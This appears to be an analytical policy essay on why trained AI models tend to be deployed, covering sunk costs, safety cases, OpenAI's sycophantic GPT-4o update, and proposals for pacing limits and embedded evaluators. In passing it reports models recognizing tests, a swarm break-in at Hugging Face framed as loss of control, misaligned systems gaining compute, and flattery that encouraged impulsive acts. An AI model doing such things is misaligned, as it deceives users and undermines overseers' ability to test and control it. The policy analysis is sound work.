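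Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards in 2025 after tests could not rule out that a model would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. Bloomberg reported that by December OpenAI was planning as though its new models could pose a "high" risk. In August 2026 OpenAI applied the same standard to Astra and paused some work on the model after several days of preliminary tests and assessments by outside experts, according to Reuters' *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra*.

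This standard puts the burden of proof on the developer only for whether the model has a dangerous ability. Unlike on the eve of the Challenger launch, doubt now counts in favor of precaution. But the result is usually that the developer adds safeguards rather than stopping the model. Anthropic released Opus 4 the same day, and on the day of the Astra finding Altman said that OpenAI was working to make the model generally available.

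That is partly reasonable. If safeguards work as well as a delay and cost a tenth as much, the break-even chance in the earlier example falls from 0.1 percent to 0.01 percent, so a company should add them on much weaker evidence. But they may not work as well, and the developer also judges whether they do.

OpenAI settled the doubt about Astra in 25 days, concluding that the model did meet the threshold. That precaution was correct, but one case doesn't establish how often such precautions are right. Anthropic's later biology tests still couldn't establish whether the risk was high, so a provisional finding in biology may last as long as the model does. The standard also becomes less useful as models improve. Once a company can't rule out danger for any new model, the finding no longer helps it choose between them, and the decision depends on whether the safeguards are good enough.

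### Safety cases for training

With a safety case, the burden is on the developer to make a good argument that others can challenge, which is a lower standard than proof. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes such arguments as "defensible," and *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) discusses what still has to happen before safety cases can substantially inform decisions.

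OpenAI's September 2026 proposal applies the idea to reinforcement learning, before a model is ready to deploy. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways*, the company wants developers to avoid rewarding models for cheating, hide the models' reasoning from automated graders, have versions of a model still in training attack that model's containment, and keep unalterable records of what agents did.

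OpenAI also recommended tracking how often models recognize that they are in a test, and blocking a run if the rate crosses a threshold. The developer would then have to stop because it could no longer gather evidence, even if it had seen no sign of danger. This addresses evaluation awareness better than running more tests, provided the company can detect when a model suspects a test without saying so.

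IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* reported that several senior people, including the head of research or a vice president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, would review each safety case, and that any one of them could veto the run. If each of three reviewers had an independent 30 percent chance of spotting a fatal flaw, at least one would spot it about 66 percent of the time. But if each also independently vetoed 10 percent of sound runs by mistake, the company would lose about 27 percent of its sound runs. In practice, colleagues who read the same document and talk to one another are not independent, so both figures would probably be lower. OpenAI also wants the performance reviews of the executives responsible for a run to take account of its safety case and of how they handled any incidents.

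Mowshowitz didn't know whether all this would be enough, but thought it would be "miles ahead of where we are today" if OpenAI fully carried it out. By November 18, OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases and that a model needed a safety review before moving from research to internal use, and again before release. It also required stronger evidence of aligned behavior throughout training. All the reviewers named in OpenAI's proposal work for the company.

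Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president of engineering, had something close to a veto over the Challenger launch in 1986. The evening before, one of the NASA managers who objected to Thiokol's advice not to launch also said he would not launch against it. Lund changed the advice after half an hour with his superiors.

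## Why a model that has been trained tends to be deployed

A reviewer who vetoes a training run before it starts saves the company most of the cost, but by the time the model is finished, the company has already spent that money. It then has a commercial reason to release the model even if a reviewer objects, because the model may still earn more than the release is likely to cost. The company's leaders may also find it hard to admit that they spent the money for nothing.

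### The same model, before and after training

Take the cost of training a model as 1. Suppose the developer expects revenue of 3, and expects the release to do the company harm worth 1 through lawsuits, repairs and lost customers. The project is worth

3 − 1 − 1 = 1,

so the company trains the model. Tests on the finished model then raise the expected harm to 2.5. If the company had known this beforehand, it would have expected

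3 − 1 − 2.5 = −0.5

and would not have trained. But it can't recover the training cost by withholding the model. Release now brings in 3 − 2.5 = 0.5 and withholding brings in nothing, so the company releases a model it would have refused to build.

Everyone in this example reasons soundly. The company trains the model if it expects harm below 2 and, once the model is trained, releases it if it expects harm below 3. The gap between the two limits equals the cost of training, so it grows as training gets more expensive.

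Now suppose the harm estimated from the tests is 3.5. Release would lose 0.5, and a company that considered only future gains and losses would withhold the model. A company that released it anyway might be showing escalation of commitment, which means continuing a course of action despite evidence against it because of what one has already invested. Its leaders might see cancellation as a loss of 1, the training cost, and release as a loss of only 0.5. Their mistake would be to count the training cost only against cancellation, when the company has lost that money either way.

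These calculations include only the harm to the company. If the company expects to bear a quarter of the total damage, a harm of 2.5 to itself means a total harm of 10. It would still release the model, so training managers to ignore past spending wouldn't protect anyone else.

The company can also repair the model. If further work costing 0.3 reduces the expected harm from 2.5 to 1, release is worth 1.7 instead of 0.5. This helps explain why developers usually respond to a worrying test result with filters or restricted access. Cancelling a model is easier when the company has something else to sell, as OpenAI did when it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra.

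### Experiments on throwing good money after bad

*Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* (Staw, 1976) reports the best-known experiment on escalation of commitment, in which 240 business students played an executive making investment decisions. Some students chose which of two product lines would receive an extra $10 million, while others learned that someone else had chosen. Both groups then saw five years of results and divided another $20 million between the two lines. Students put far more into a failing line when they had chosen it themselves. This suggests that bad news can make people invest more if they feel responsible for the original decision.

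Attempts to repeat the experiment have had mixed results. Michał Białek and two colleagues reported a clear failure in Economics and Business Review (2021). Their 365 participants put more money into the successful line, and who had made the first choice made no detectable difference. But the researchers left out a step in which Staw's students briefly justified that choice in writing, because they thought it was irrelevant and might confuse the results. If people escalate to defend themselves, leaving it out could have weakened the effect.

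FORRT's catalogue of replications, in its entry *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, also lists a 2022 attempt with a mixed result. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025), which was preregistered, found partial support for Staw.

Other experiments vary the money already spent, known as the sunk cost. In *The Psychology of Sunk Cost*, Arkes and Blumer (1985) randomly charged buyers of season tickets to a university theater either the full price of $15 or a price discounted by $2 or $7. Over the first five plays, people who had paid full price used 4.11 tickets on average, compared with 3.32 for those with the small discount and 3.29 for those with the large one. The tickets gave everyone the same right to attend, so the price should not have mattered once people had paid. But the analysis included only 54 buyers, the result was barely significant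 in a one-sided test, and the difference disappeared over the last five plays.

Their questionnaires produced much larger effects. In one, an airline had spent most of its $10 million budget on a plane that radar couldn't detect. With the project 90 percent complete, a rival began selling a faster and cheaper plane. Of 48 students asked to imagine themselves as the airline's president, 41 said they would spend the last $1 million to finish the project. In another version, the airline had spent nothing and an employee suggested using $1 million to develop such a plane. In that version, 10 of 60 said yes.

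Spending $1 million on a nearly finished project might buy a better plane than spending it on a new one. Arkes and Blumer therefore raised the budget for the new plane to $10 million, and again 10 of 60 students said yes. But this created a different problem, because students now had to spend 10 times as much to get a plane. Finishing is often cheaper than starting, which is a sensible reason to continue, unrelated to regret over past spending.

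Donald Conlon and Howard Garland varied the money already spent and the degree of completion separately in five experiments. Nearness to completion had a substantial effect each time, while the money already spent had almost none. *Cleaning Up the Big Muddy* (Sleesman, Conlon and colleagues, 2012) later used a meta-analysis, which statistically combines many studies, to compare the explanations for escalation that researchers had proposed over more than 35 years. These included personal responsibility, sunk costs and nearness to completion. A meta-analysis covers far more people than any single experiment, but it can overstate an effect if researchers left their failed experiments unpublished.

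*Revisiting the Psychology of Waste* repeated three later studies by Arkes on people's dislike of appearing wasteful, and two of them held up. The research as a whole makes it likely that people sometimes persist for bad reasons, but it doesn't reliably show how often. Staw's finding about responsibility is less secure than its fame suggests.

### What carries over to AI companies

Some of this evidence fits AI developers fairly well. *A Meta-Analysis Comparing the Sunk Cost Effect for IT and Non-IT Projects* combined 20 experiments and found a large sunk cost effect, which was stronger in information technology projects than in others. A trained model is also almost complete, so a developer's urge to finish is strongest when the evidence of danger is best.

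Students in the airline experiment were also more optimistic about the plane when the company had already spent money on it. They put its chance of financial success at 41 percent on average, compared with 34 percent among students considering a new project. If a developer lowered its estimate of harm by a similar proportion, a harm of 3.5 would look like about 2.9, and release would seem worthwhile. Leaders who have no agreed way to measure misalignment can easily make this kind of error, and may make it sincerely.

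The experiments differ from a release decision in other ways. Most participants were students spending imaginary money, whereas an AI company has a board, lawyers and competitors. The students were deciding whether to put more money into a failing investment, but a developer may need to spend little more to release a model, and that model may succeed commercially while harming other people.

AI companies also abandon expensive models that disappoint them, as Meta did with Behemoth and Google reportedly did with Gemini 3.5 Pro. If sunk costs drove these decisions, we would expect the companies to have released the models anyway. It seems more likely that the main pressure to release a dangerous model is the money it can still earn, and that sunk costs make some decisions worse.

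A company's earlier mistakes may also affect whether it deploys a model. Nickel, Schuhmacher and Kuester, in *How decision failures shape escalation of commitment* (2026), ran two experiments with 302 innovation managers. Managers who had wrongly kept an earlier project alive expected to regret doing so again, which made some of them quicker to stop. Those who had dropped a promising project too soon feared repeating that mistake, and some became more willing to continue. An AI company that once delayed a harmless model, as OpenAI did with GPT-2, might therefore be readier to release the next one, while a company whose model has broken into someone else's computers might become more cautious. Both effects depended on the managers' temperaments, so they are a weak basis for predicting what a particular company will do.

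Teaching people about sunk costs probably won't remove the problem. Arkes and Blumer asked students to imagine that they had paid $100 for one ski trip and $50 for another, expected to enjoy the $50 trip more, and had to choose between them. About a third of students in an economics class chose the $100 trip, although they had learned about sunk costs that semester. The proportion was similar among psychology students who had never taken economics.

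Changing who decides may be more useful. When Arkes and Blumer described the airline in the third person, 64 percent of students said they would finish the plane, compared with 85 percent of those who imagined themselves as president. The ski-trip questions showed no such difference, so Arkes and Blumer drew no firm conclusion. Dunegan, Barton and Duchon, in *An Empirical Test of Staw and Ross Prescriptions*, studied a working organization and found conditional support for giving the later decision to someone who had not made the first. At OpenAI, the same leaders decide whether to train a model and whether to deploy it.

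### GPT-4o and the launch date

OpenAI announced GPT-4o on May 13, 2024, the day before Google's annual developer conference. In July, The Washington Post reported that members of the safety team had felt pressure to rush a new set of tests for catastrophic risks. "We basically failed at the process," one unnamed person told the newspaper. OpenAI's leaders had already chosen the launch date, and before the tests began, the company had invited employees to a party to celebrate the model.

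A member of OpenAI's preparedness team, which ran the tests, told the Post that the team had completed them in a week. This person said that was enough time, but acknowledged that the schedule had been tight and said the company was rethinking its approach. A spokeswoman, Lindsey Held, said OpenAI "didn't cut corners on our safety process" but recognized that the launch had been stressful. OpenAI had also held back some of the model's audio and video features. In June it postponed the new voice mode by a month, partly to improve the model's ability to detect and refuse certain content.

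In September The Wall Street Journal gave a harsher account, in which safety staff had nine days and worked 20-hour shifts. It reported that a post-launch analysis found the model more persuasive than OpenAI's internal standards allowed. But OpenAI's August safety report had rated GPT-4o's persuasiveness as "medium," which the company's framework permitted, and an outsider can't easily reconcile the two accounts.

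Neither newspaper reported that OpenAI's leaders knew of a danger and launched anyway, so this was not a release at a harm of 3.5. The fault was setting the launch date before scheduling the tests. When a company does this, the people running the tests know that a bad result will disrupt everyone's plans, and they have little time to investigate anything odd. Escalation may have contributed, since the company had already committed itself in front of its staff. But launching just before Google's event was valuable, so a purely forward-looking company would also have been reluctant to wait.

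Jan Leike resigned that same week. He and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, who also left, had led the team responsible for controlling future superintelligent systems. In a series of posts on May 17, Leike wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products." He said he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about its priorities for some time, and that his team had sometimes struggled to get enough computing power. He thought the company should put much more of its effort into preparing for the next generations of models. Altman agreed that OpenAI had a lot more to do and said it was committed to doing it.

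Leike did not mention the GPT-4o tests, and he may have decided to leave before they began, so his statement is better evidence about OpenAI's usual practices than about this launch. He was in a position to know how the company divided its staff and computers between products and safety, but he was leaving after a long disagreement and was not a neutral observer.

### The April 2025 update

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (May 2025) is more useful because it describes the decision to release a later version of GPT-4o. On April 24 and 25, 2025, the company rolled out an update that made the model sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI says the model also validated people's doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

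OpenAI had combined several changes that each looked helpful alone. One was a new reward based on whether users clicked thumbs-up or thumbs-down on an answer. The company thought that together these changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

Before the release, the automated tests looked good, and so did the A/B tests, in which OpenAI compared the responses of a small number of users trying the new version with those of people using the old one. Some expert testers, however, had said that the model's behavior felt slightly off. They hadn't identified sycophancy as the problem, and OpenAI had no test for it in its release process. These impressions were the company's only grounds for withholding the update, and it went ahead because users seemed to like the model. It later wrote that "this was the wrong call."

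As on the eve of the Challenger launch, people who wanted to proceed overruled those who had doubts they couldn't quantify. OpenAI also relied on an A/B test, which was especially poor at detecting sycophancy. People tend to like flattery, so a model can score well because it is sycophantic. Testing more users in the same way would have made the company more confident without revealing the problem.

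Sunk costs can't explain much of this release, because the update modified an existing model and cost far less than a new pretraining run. OpenAI could have kept the previous version in service at little cost. It released the update anyway, which suggests that habit and favorable metrics can be enough to get a model deployed.

By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI could see that something was wrong with its model update. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. OpenAI could do this because the model ran on its own computers, but millions of people had already used the update.

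OpenAI then promised to treat hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality problems as possible reasons to block a launch, even if it couldn't measure them precisely and the A/B tests looked good. It also planned to give hands-on testing more weight, add tests for sycophancy, let some users try models early and announce even subtle updates. These changes address what went wrong, since a tester's unease can now stop a release without measurements to support it. But someone still has to decide how much unease is enough to stop one. OpenAI's cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra is consistent with these commitments.

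Taking a model away becomes harder once people are attached to it. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, many users objected, and the company restored the old model for paying customers within days. This was a commercial replacement, not a safety recall, but a recall would have met some of the same resistance.

### A withheld model still exists

A company that resists the pressure to release a trained model still has the weights, and its employees may want to use them.

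In *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), Stix, Pistillo and colleagues at Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, were especially concerned that a company would use its best systems to automate AI research. If such a system were misaligned, it might influence the design of its successors or gain access to more computers while the people supervising it fell behind. The company might also acquire great economic and political power before anyone outside knew what its systems could do.

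They noted that dangerous work in other industries, such as work on pathogens and new drugs, is regulated before a product goes on sale. They recommended that safety frameworks cover internal use, that companies restrict who can use a system and what it can do, and that they share some information with governments. Their scenarios were partly speculative in 2025. The Hugging Face break-in has since made the concern about unreleased models harder to dismiss, although nobody has shown a model taking over a company's research.

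Internal use also changes the earlier calculation. At a harm of 2.5, release was worth 0.5. If the company could instead use the model privately for a benefit of 1, with an expected harm to itself of 0.3, withholding it would be worth 0.7, so the company would prefer not to release it. That decision could look like restraint, but the company would have a strong reason to keep running the model, and outsiders would know less about it than if it were on sale.

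A trained model can also be stolen. A thief who copies the weights gets the model without the company's filters or monitoring, and the models a company considers too dangerous to release may be the ones other people most want to steal. If, for illustration, the risk of theft were 5 percent a year, it would be about 14 percent over three years. Deleting every copy would remove the risk, but the company would also give up any future use of the model.

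A company that withholds a model can also reconsider later. A rival may release something similar, revenue may fall short, or new managers may judge the danger differently. If there were a 10 percent chance each quarter that the company changed its mind, it would have about a 57 percent chance of releasing the model within two years. It may have good reasons, such as better safeguards. But those who object have to succeed every time the question comes up, because a single decision in favor is enough to release the model.

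### Where stopping costs least

The cheapest point at which to stop is before pretraining. The company then avoids the whole cost of the run, and there are no weights to steal or to tempt its staff. In the earlier example, a company partway through training should continue if the expected harm is less than the revenue minus the money it still has to spend. The limit therefore rises as the run proceeds:

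| Share of training cost already spent | Company stops if it expects harm above |
|---|---|
| None | 2 |
| A quarter | 2.25 |
| Half | 2.5 |
| Nine tenths | 2.9 |
| All of it | 3 |

Companies and their critics can both exploit this. Arkes and Blumer quote a nuclear industry executive who wanted to start building plants before opponents could challenge the licenses. With a million tons of steel and concrete in the ground, he said, "no one in their right mind will stop us." Arkes and Blumer considered this reasoning irrational, but it may be sound if completing a nearly finished plant costs little. An AI company that reviews a model only after training creates the same situation, even if nobody intends it.

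Canceling a training run is cheapest before it starts, but that is also when the company knows least about the model. Anthropic was in this position when it delayed its next pretraining run. A company deciding this early will sometimes cancel a run that would have been harmless or start one that it later regrets.

A company can reduce this difficulty by deciding before training which results would prevent release, and by giving the later decision to people who didn't approve the run. Suppose that before training it sees an even chance that the harm will be 1 or 2.5. If it will release the model either way, the run has an expected value of 0.25. If it has credibly promised to withhold the model at 2.5, the expected value falls to zero, and the company has no financial reason to start. A promise about release therefore also discourages risky training, but only if the company believes it will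 keep the promise when the model is finished.

The company has another chance to stop between pretraining and reinforcement learning. By then it has spent much of the money, but it can test the pretrained model before training it to pursue difficult tasks with tools. Stopping at that point costs more than never starting but less than cancelling a finished product, and it leaves the company with weights to guard.

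## Shared limits and outside authority to stop development

A company that stops before pretraining saves the most money, but it still falls behind any rival that starts on schedule. In 2026, people at the leading developers proposed limits that would apply to all of these companies at once, and some asked governments to enforce them.

### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

In July 2026, employees of every American frontier developer signed an open letter titled "Pacing the Frontier." They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development," meaning the use of AI to build better AI. More than 1,300 people signed, according to *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?* by Fist and Khan of the Institute for Progress, a think tank.

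The signers asked for the ability to slow down, not for an immediate slowdown. According to Fist and Khan, the request rests on three claims: that developers are close to fully automating AI research, that this would pose serious risks, and that an option to slow down is a good way to deal with them. Beyond that, the signers wanted different things. Leo Gao of OpenAI compared what is coming to a "runaway nuclear chain reaction." Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who also signed, wrote that most signers he knew had in mind a temporary slowdown to a pace still much faster than today's, as quoted by Mowshowitz in *The Pacing of the Frontier*.

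OpenAI and Anthropic, both employers of signers, publicly supported the letter, and Altman said that OpenAI had helped shape its language, Axios reported. The companies could endorse it easily because it committed them to nothing until a government acted.

The claim about automation gained support in November. METR reviewed Anthropic's internal data and estimated that the company's AI was improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR gave a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times and thought AI's own research work probably explained most of the increase, according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said many of METR's conclusions matched his own. But doubling the speed of progress is well short of full automation.

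### Amodei's proposals for a law

Amodei had already called in June for mandatory testing of advanced models and government power to block dangerous ones, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). In his September essay he proposed three steps: evaluators inside each company, common standards among developers in democratic countries, and an attempt at agreement with authoritarian governments. He warned that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable swarm like the one that attacked Hugging Face might take over the entire internet. He also noted that some coordination among companies would be "legally challenging," presumably partly because antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors.

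In November he outlined a federal law with five parts, which Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* summarizes:

- **Risk assessments.** A company would assess the dangers before training a frontier model or using it internally.
- **Testing and auditing.** Independent testers would examine models, and the government could block unsafe ones.
- **Embedded evaluators.** Outsiders would work inside each company with access like an employee's.
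- **A speed limit.** A company would wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop a more advanced one.
- **Pacing.** Companies would have to meet safety thresholds before advancing further.

Amodei would also let states pass stricter laws, and he would not protect a company from lawsuits merely because it had complied with the federal law.

He compares the waiting period to a control rod in a nuclear reactor. If each model helps build its successor, a 60-day wait would limit the chain to about six generations a year and a 90-day wait to about four, compared with 26 under Anthropic's 14-day rule. A qualified agency could extend the wait. But the company could keep using its previous model during the wait, so the law would not undo any speedup that model had already provided.

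Google's conduct helps explain why Amodei wants a law, because a wait by Anthropic alone does nothing to slow Google. *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that, the day before Amodei published his essay, Google DeepMind credited self-improvement for a leap in its Gemini models.

Mowshowitz supported most of the plan but doubted that the testing requirement would change much, since the major developers already test their models. He wanted Anthropic to propose which test result should stop a model and who should decide, because a law has to specify both.

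### Evaluators inside the companies

A shared limit depends on companies knowing that their rivals are keeping it. In the earlier example of a five-team race, each team chose a safety level of 0.4, and the chance of disaster was 60 percent. If a rule raised every team to 0.8, the chance would fall to 20 percent. If one team secretly stayed at 0.4, it would win the race 40 percent of the time instead of 20, and the chance of disaster would rise to 36 percent. Amodei regards embedded evaluators as the key to verifying any promise to slow down. He cites banking, where regulators sometimes place supervisors inside banks.

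Anthropic has come closest to providing the access it promised. It announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 15, 2026) that it had begun giving METR employee-like access. Six METR staff have company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may dispute in public without revealing what Anthropic removed.

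Other evaluators get less. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing one chapter of an Anthropic risk report and needs the company's approval to publish.

Redactions can still remove a great deal. They did so in METR's November review of Anthropic's speed, which took place under a separate arrangement that began before the embedded program. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), McCandlish accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and would show other developers how to go faster. That is a serious reason, but the redactions mean the public has to trust METR on much of what matters most.

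Altman pledged in September that OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment, but it has not yet done so in the agreements it signed with four evaluators on November 16. OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo Research on grounds of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, and it chooses which employees Apollo may interview. Transluce has access only to models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved. OpenAI also acknowledged that METR's assessment would be narrower than METR had proposed. These details come from *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) in Mother Jones, whose parent organization is suing OpenAI.

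According to ITPro, OpenAI says evaluators will receive model snapshots, source code, training data and monitoring systems, depending on what each assessment needs. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) praised the choice of evaluators but concluded that the agreements fell short of Altman's pledge. He hoped they would lead to full access.

Companies have some reason to be careful about which outsiders they give access to. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its keys for public models and later probed its systems, though it believed they had reached nothing sensitive.

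Evaluators also need time. The three researchers who investigated the Hugging Face break-in had a total of six days at OpenAI. They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they described as having "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers." As the companies describe the current arrangements, evaluators can publish a warning but can't stop a training run.

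### Pachocki's common limits

On November 22, Pachocki proposed a limit on the models themselves. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, he argued that developers should compare their models by perplexity and agree not to pass certain scores until their safety methods had improved.

A language model divides text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to each possible next token. Perplexity measures how surprised the model is by the token that actually follows. If the model gave the correct tokens in a text the probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on up to *p*ₙ, its log-perplexity is

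−(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *n*.

A lower score means better predictions, and a model that predicted every correct token with certainty would score zero. OpenAI tests its models on text kept out of their training, currently code from its own internal systems. The third column below converts each score into the typical probability (the geometric mean) that the model gave the correct token.

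| Model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability | Abilities Pachocki connects with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% | Productive step-by-step reasoning |
| A later OpenAI model | about 0.76 | 47% | Groundbreaking results in mathematics |
| Future models | 0.68 to 0.70 | 50 to 51% | Not yet known |

Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" at scores from 0.68 to 0.70 but doesn't know what they will be. He points out that nobody could have predicted which abilities would come with the earlier scores. He also expects models in this range to be harder to audit and more likely to recognize tests.

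Pachocki proposes that developers agree on a first limit, measured by perplexity and other indicators, and on a concrete milestone they must reach before passing it. His example of a milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, which he had described as becoming less dependable. Developers would then set further limits in the same way. The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development* notes that he did not say what the first limit should be or when it should take effect.

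He sees urgency because of what happened in mathematics. OpenAI had been giving its models open problems for more than a year, and major results began to come in quick succession once it upgraded to the model that scored about 0.76. He thinks AI could produce a similar burst of discoveries about pretraining as soon as 2027, and that progress on alignment and monitoring probably won't keep up.

Unlike a capability threshold, a perplexity limit doesn't require engineers to know which dangerous abilities to test for. Perplexity also reflects improvements in training methods, which a limit on computing power alone would miss.

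Perplexity scores are hard to compare between companies and omit gains made after pretraining. Pachocki concedes that perplexity also doesn't correspond to any task people care about, and that nobody knows the lowest achievable score because part of any text is unpredictable.

It is hard to choose a limit because the lowest possible score is unknown. If it were 0.6, a model that improved from 0.76 to 0.70 would have covered about 38 percent of the distance to it. If it were 0.3, the same improvement would have covered only 13 percent. Pachocki expects small improvements near the minimum to bring larger leaps in intelligence, so a limit that looks cautious might not be.

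Leaving out later training is more damaging. Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's graph puts GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 close together, although nearly three years separate them. Most of the company's progress in that period came from reinforcement learning and reasoning. A limit set slightly below GPT-4's score in 2023 would have allowed almost all of that progress.

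Mowshowitz also questioned how much of the jump in mathematics came from lower perplexity, since many things about the models were improving at once. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) concludes that perplexity doesn't always favor the more accurate model. A model that is right more often can score worse if it is too confident when it is wrong.

### Scores that do not compare

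The AI policy researcher David Manheim (2026) objected in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI. Suppose two models predict a 1,000-word passage equally well, so the sum in the formula above is 1,000 for both. If one company divides the passage into 1,250 tokens and the other into 1,500, their models score 0.80 and 0.67. The second model would seem to have passed through Pachocki's range, although it predicts the passage no better than the first.

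Manheim acknowledged that Pachocki's phrase "and other measurements" leaves room for a correction. Three OpenAI employees, including Joshua Achiam, quickly replied that the company had not made a specific proposal and that adjusting for tokens was easy. Manheim thought a company seeking a common rule in good faith shouldn't leave its rivals to explain why the rule needs adjusting to be fair.

The technical problem has solutions. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of AI at Microsoft, suggested dividing the total by the number of bytes in the text, which doesn't depend on how a company splits text into tokens. *The Weighted Perplexity Benchmark* rescales each model's score to a common number of tokens. Microsoft has already published one comparable score. With OpenAI's permission, it tested its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's data using the same tokens and got 0.819, close to the score of GPT-5.6 Sol's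 base model.

Anthropic had not published its scores by late November. Mowshowitz urged it to publish them, but thought securities law might prevent this until the company's post-offering quiet period ends on December 14.

Zach Stein-Perlman, who follows AI companies' safety practices, objected that a company could easily make its perplexity score worse on purpose while barely weakening the abilities it cares about. He also thought a limit on finished models would let research on better methods accumulate, so a company or a thief could use it all at once when the limit ended. He preferred caps on computing power. Manheim thought perplexity was harder to game than most measures, but agreed that limiting pretraining alone was not enough. He would stop all training until developers had agreed on rules.

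### Who can order a stop now

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026 and pledged to work with outside evaluators. The accord has had some influence, since OpenAI cited it when announcing its November agreements, but it is voluntary and nobody can use it to make a company stop development.

The European Union has more authority. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can demand information, evaluate a model, and ask the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall it. If the developer refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers mainly concern models that companies offer in Europe, and would be much harder to use against a training run in the United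 States.

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and it protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act, which imposes similar duties, takes effect in January 2027. Neither law requires developers to get permission before training a model.

California also sued OpenAI in November. In the lawsuit, Bonta described the Hugging Face break-in as one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. Judges can order a company to change its conduct as well as pay, but a contested case can take years, and the developer may release several generations of models in that time. Amodei wants to keep this kind of liability but doesn't think it is enough alone. Because a lawsuit usually follows the harm, it is little use against an irreversible catastrophe.

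The US government has interrupted a release without a law written for AI. In June, its export controls led Anthropic to switch off Fable 5 and Mythos 5, but they did not require the company to stop training.

### Objections to slowing everyone

The most common objection is that an American law would not bind rivals in China. Amodei wrote that American developers are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). If each 90-day wait delayed American progress by its full length, two waits would use up a six-month lead. The actual delay would be shorter, because researchers would keep working and older models would remain in use.

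Amodei wants to slow China as well. He supports three bills that would track exported AI chips more closely, restrict sales of chipmaking equipment, and ban sales of Nvidia's more advanced Blackwell chips to China for 18 months, according to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*. This could protect the American lead, but his September plan also depends on eventually reaching an agreement with China. Chinese officials may be less willing to accept limits from a country trying to keep them behind, or more willing if they expect to lose the race.

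Another objection is that large companies will capture the regulator. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the video startup Argil, complained that Amodei wrote at length about aligning AI but not about aligning the officials who could switch it off. He thought that if only rich companies could afford to follow the rules, they could use them to shut out newcomers. A startup that builds products on existing models would probably notice little change, but one trying to develop frontier models would face new costs. Amodei's support for stricter state laws and full liability is evidence against a purely selfish motive, since both would expose Anthropic to legal risk too.

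There is some reason to fear that officials will misuse such a power, since by Anthropic's account the bypass that prompted the June controls gave attackers no new ability. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, proposes that any new rule should target only research that could cause serious and irreversible harm, and should avoid putting cautious companies at a disadvantage or concentrating power in a few companies.

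Slowing down could also delay new medicines and other benefits. Axios wrote that roughly 40 percent of the stock market is now tied to expectations about AI, so a slowdown could hurt even people who don't use it. If AI reached a dangerous threshold, Fist and colleagues suggest giving companies incentives to move resources from the riskiest research into safety or wider use of existing AI. This might preserve many of the benefits, though they aren't certain that slowing down would do more good than harm even then.

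President Trump opposes broad restrictions on AI development, and his administration has encouraged companies to regulate themselves. The Democrats' victories in the November midterm elections made safety legislation more likely, but Congress needs a two-thirds vote in both chambers to override a veto. Even if Amodei's law passed, Trump's administration would decide whether to block a model. It might rarely use that power, but the June export controls showed that it will sometimes intervene.

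Amodei's plan also had critics who thought it was too weak. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban superintelligent AI permanently. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reported that Amodei's proposals met a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic.

### Whether outside rules can replace safety culture

Outside rules can do some things that company culture has struggled to do. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause because its rivals had made no such promise, and a law binding all of them would remove much of that reason. A fixed waiting period also applies whether or not a company's leaders are worried.

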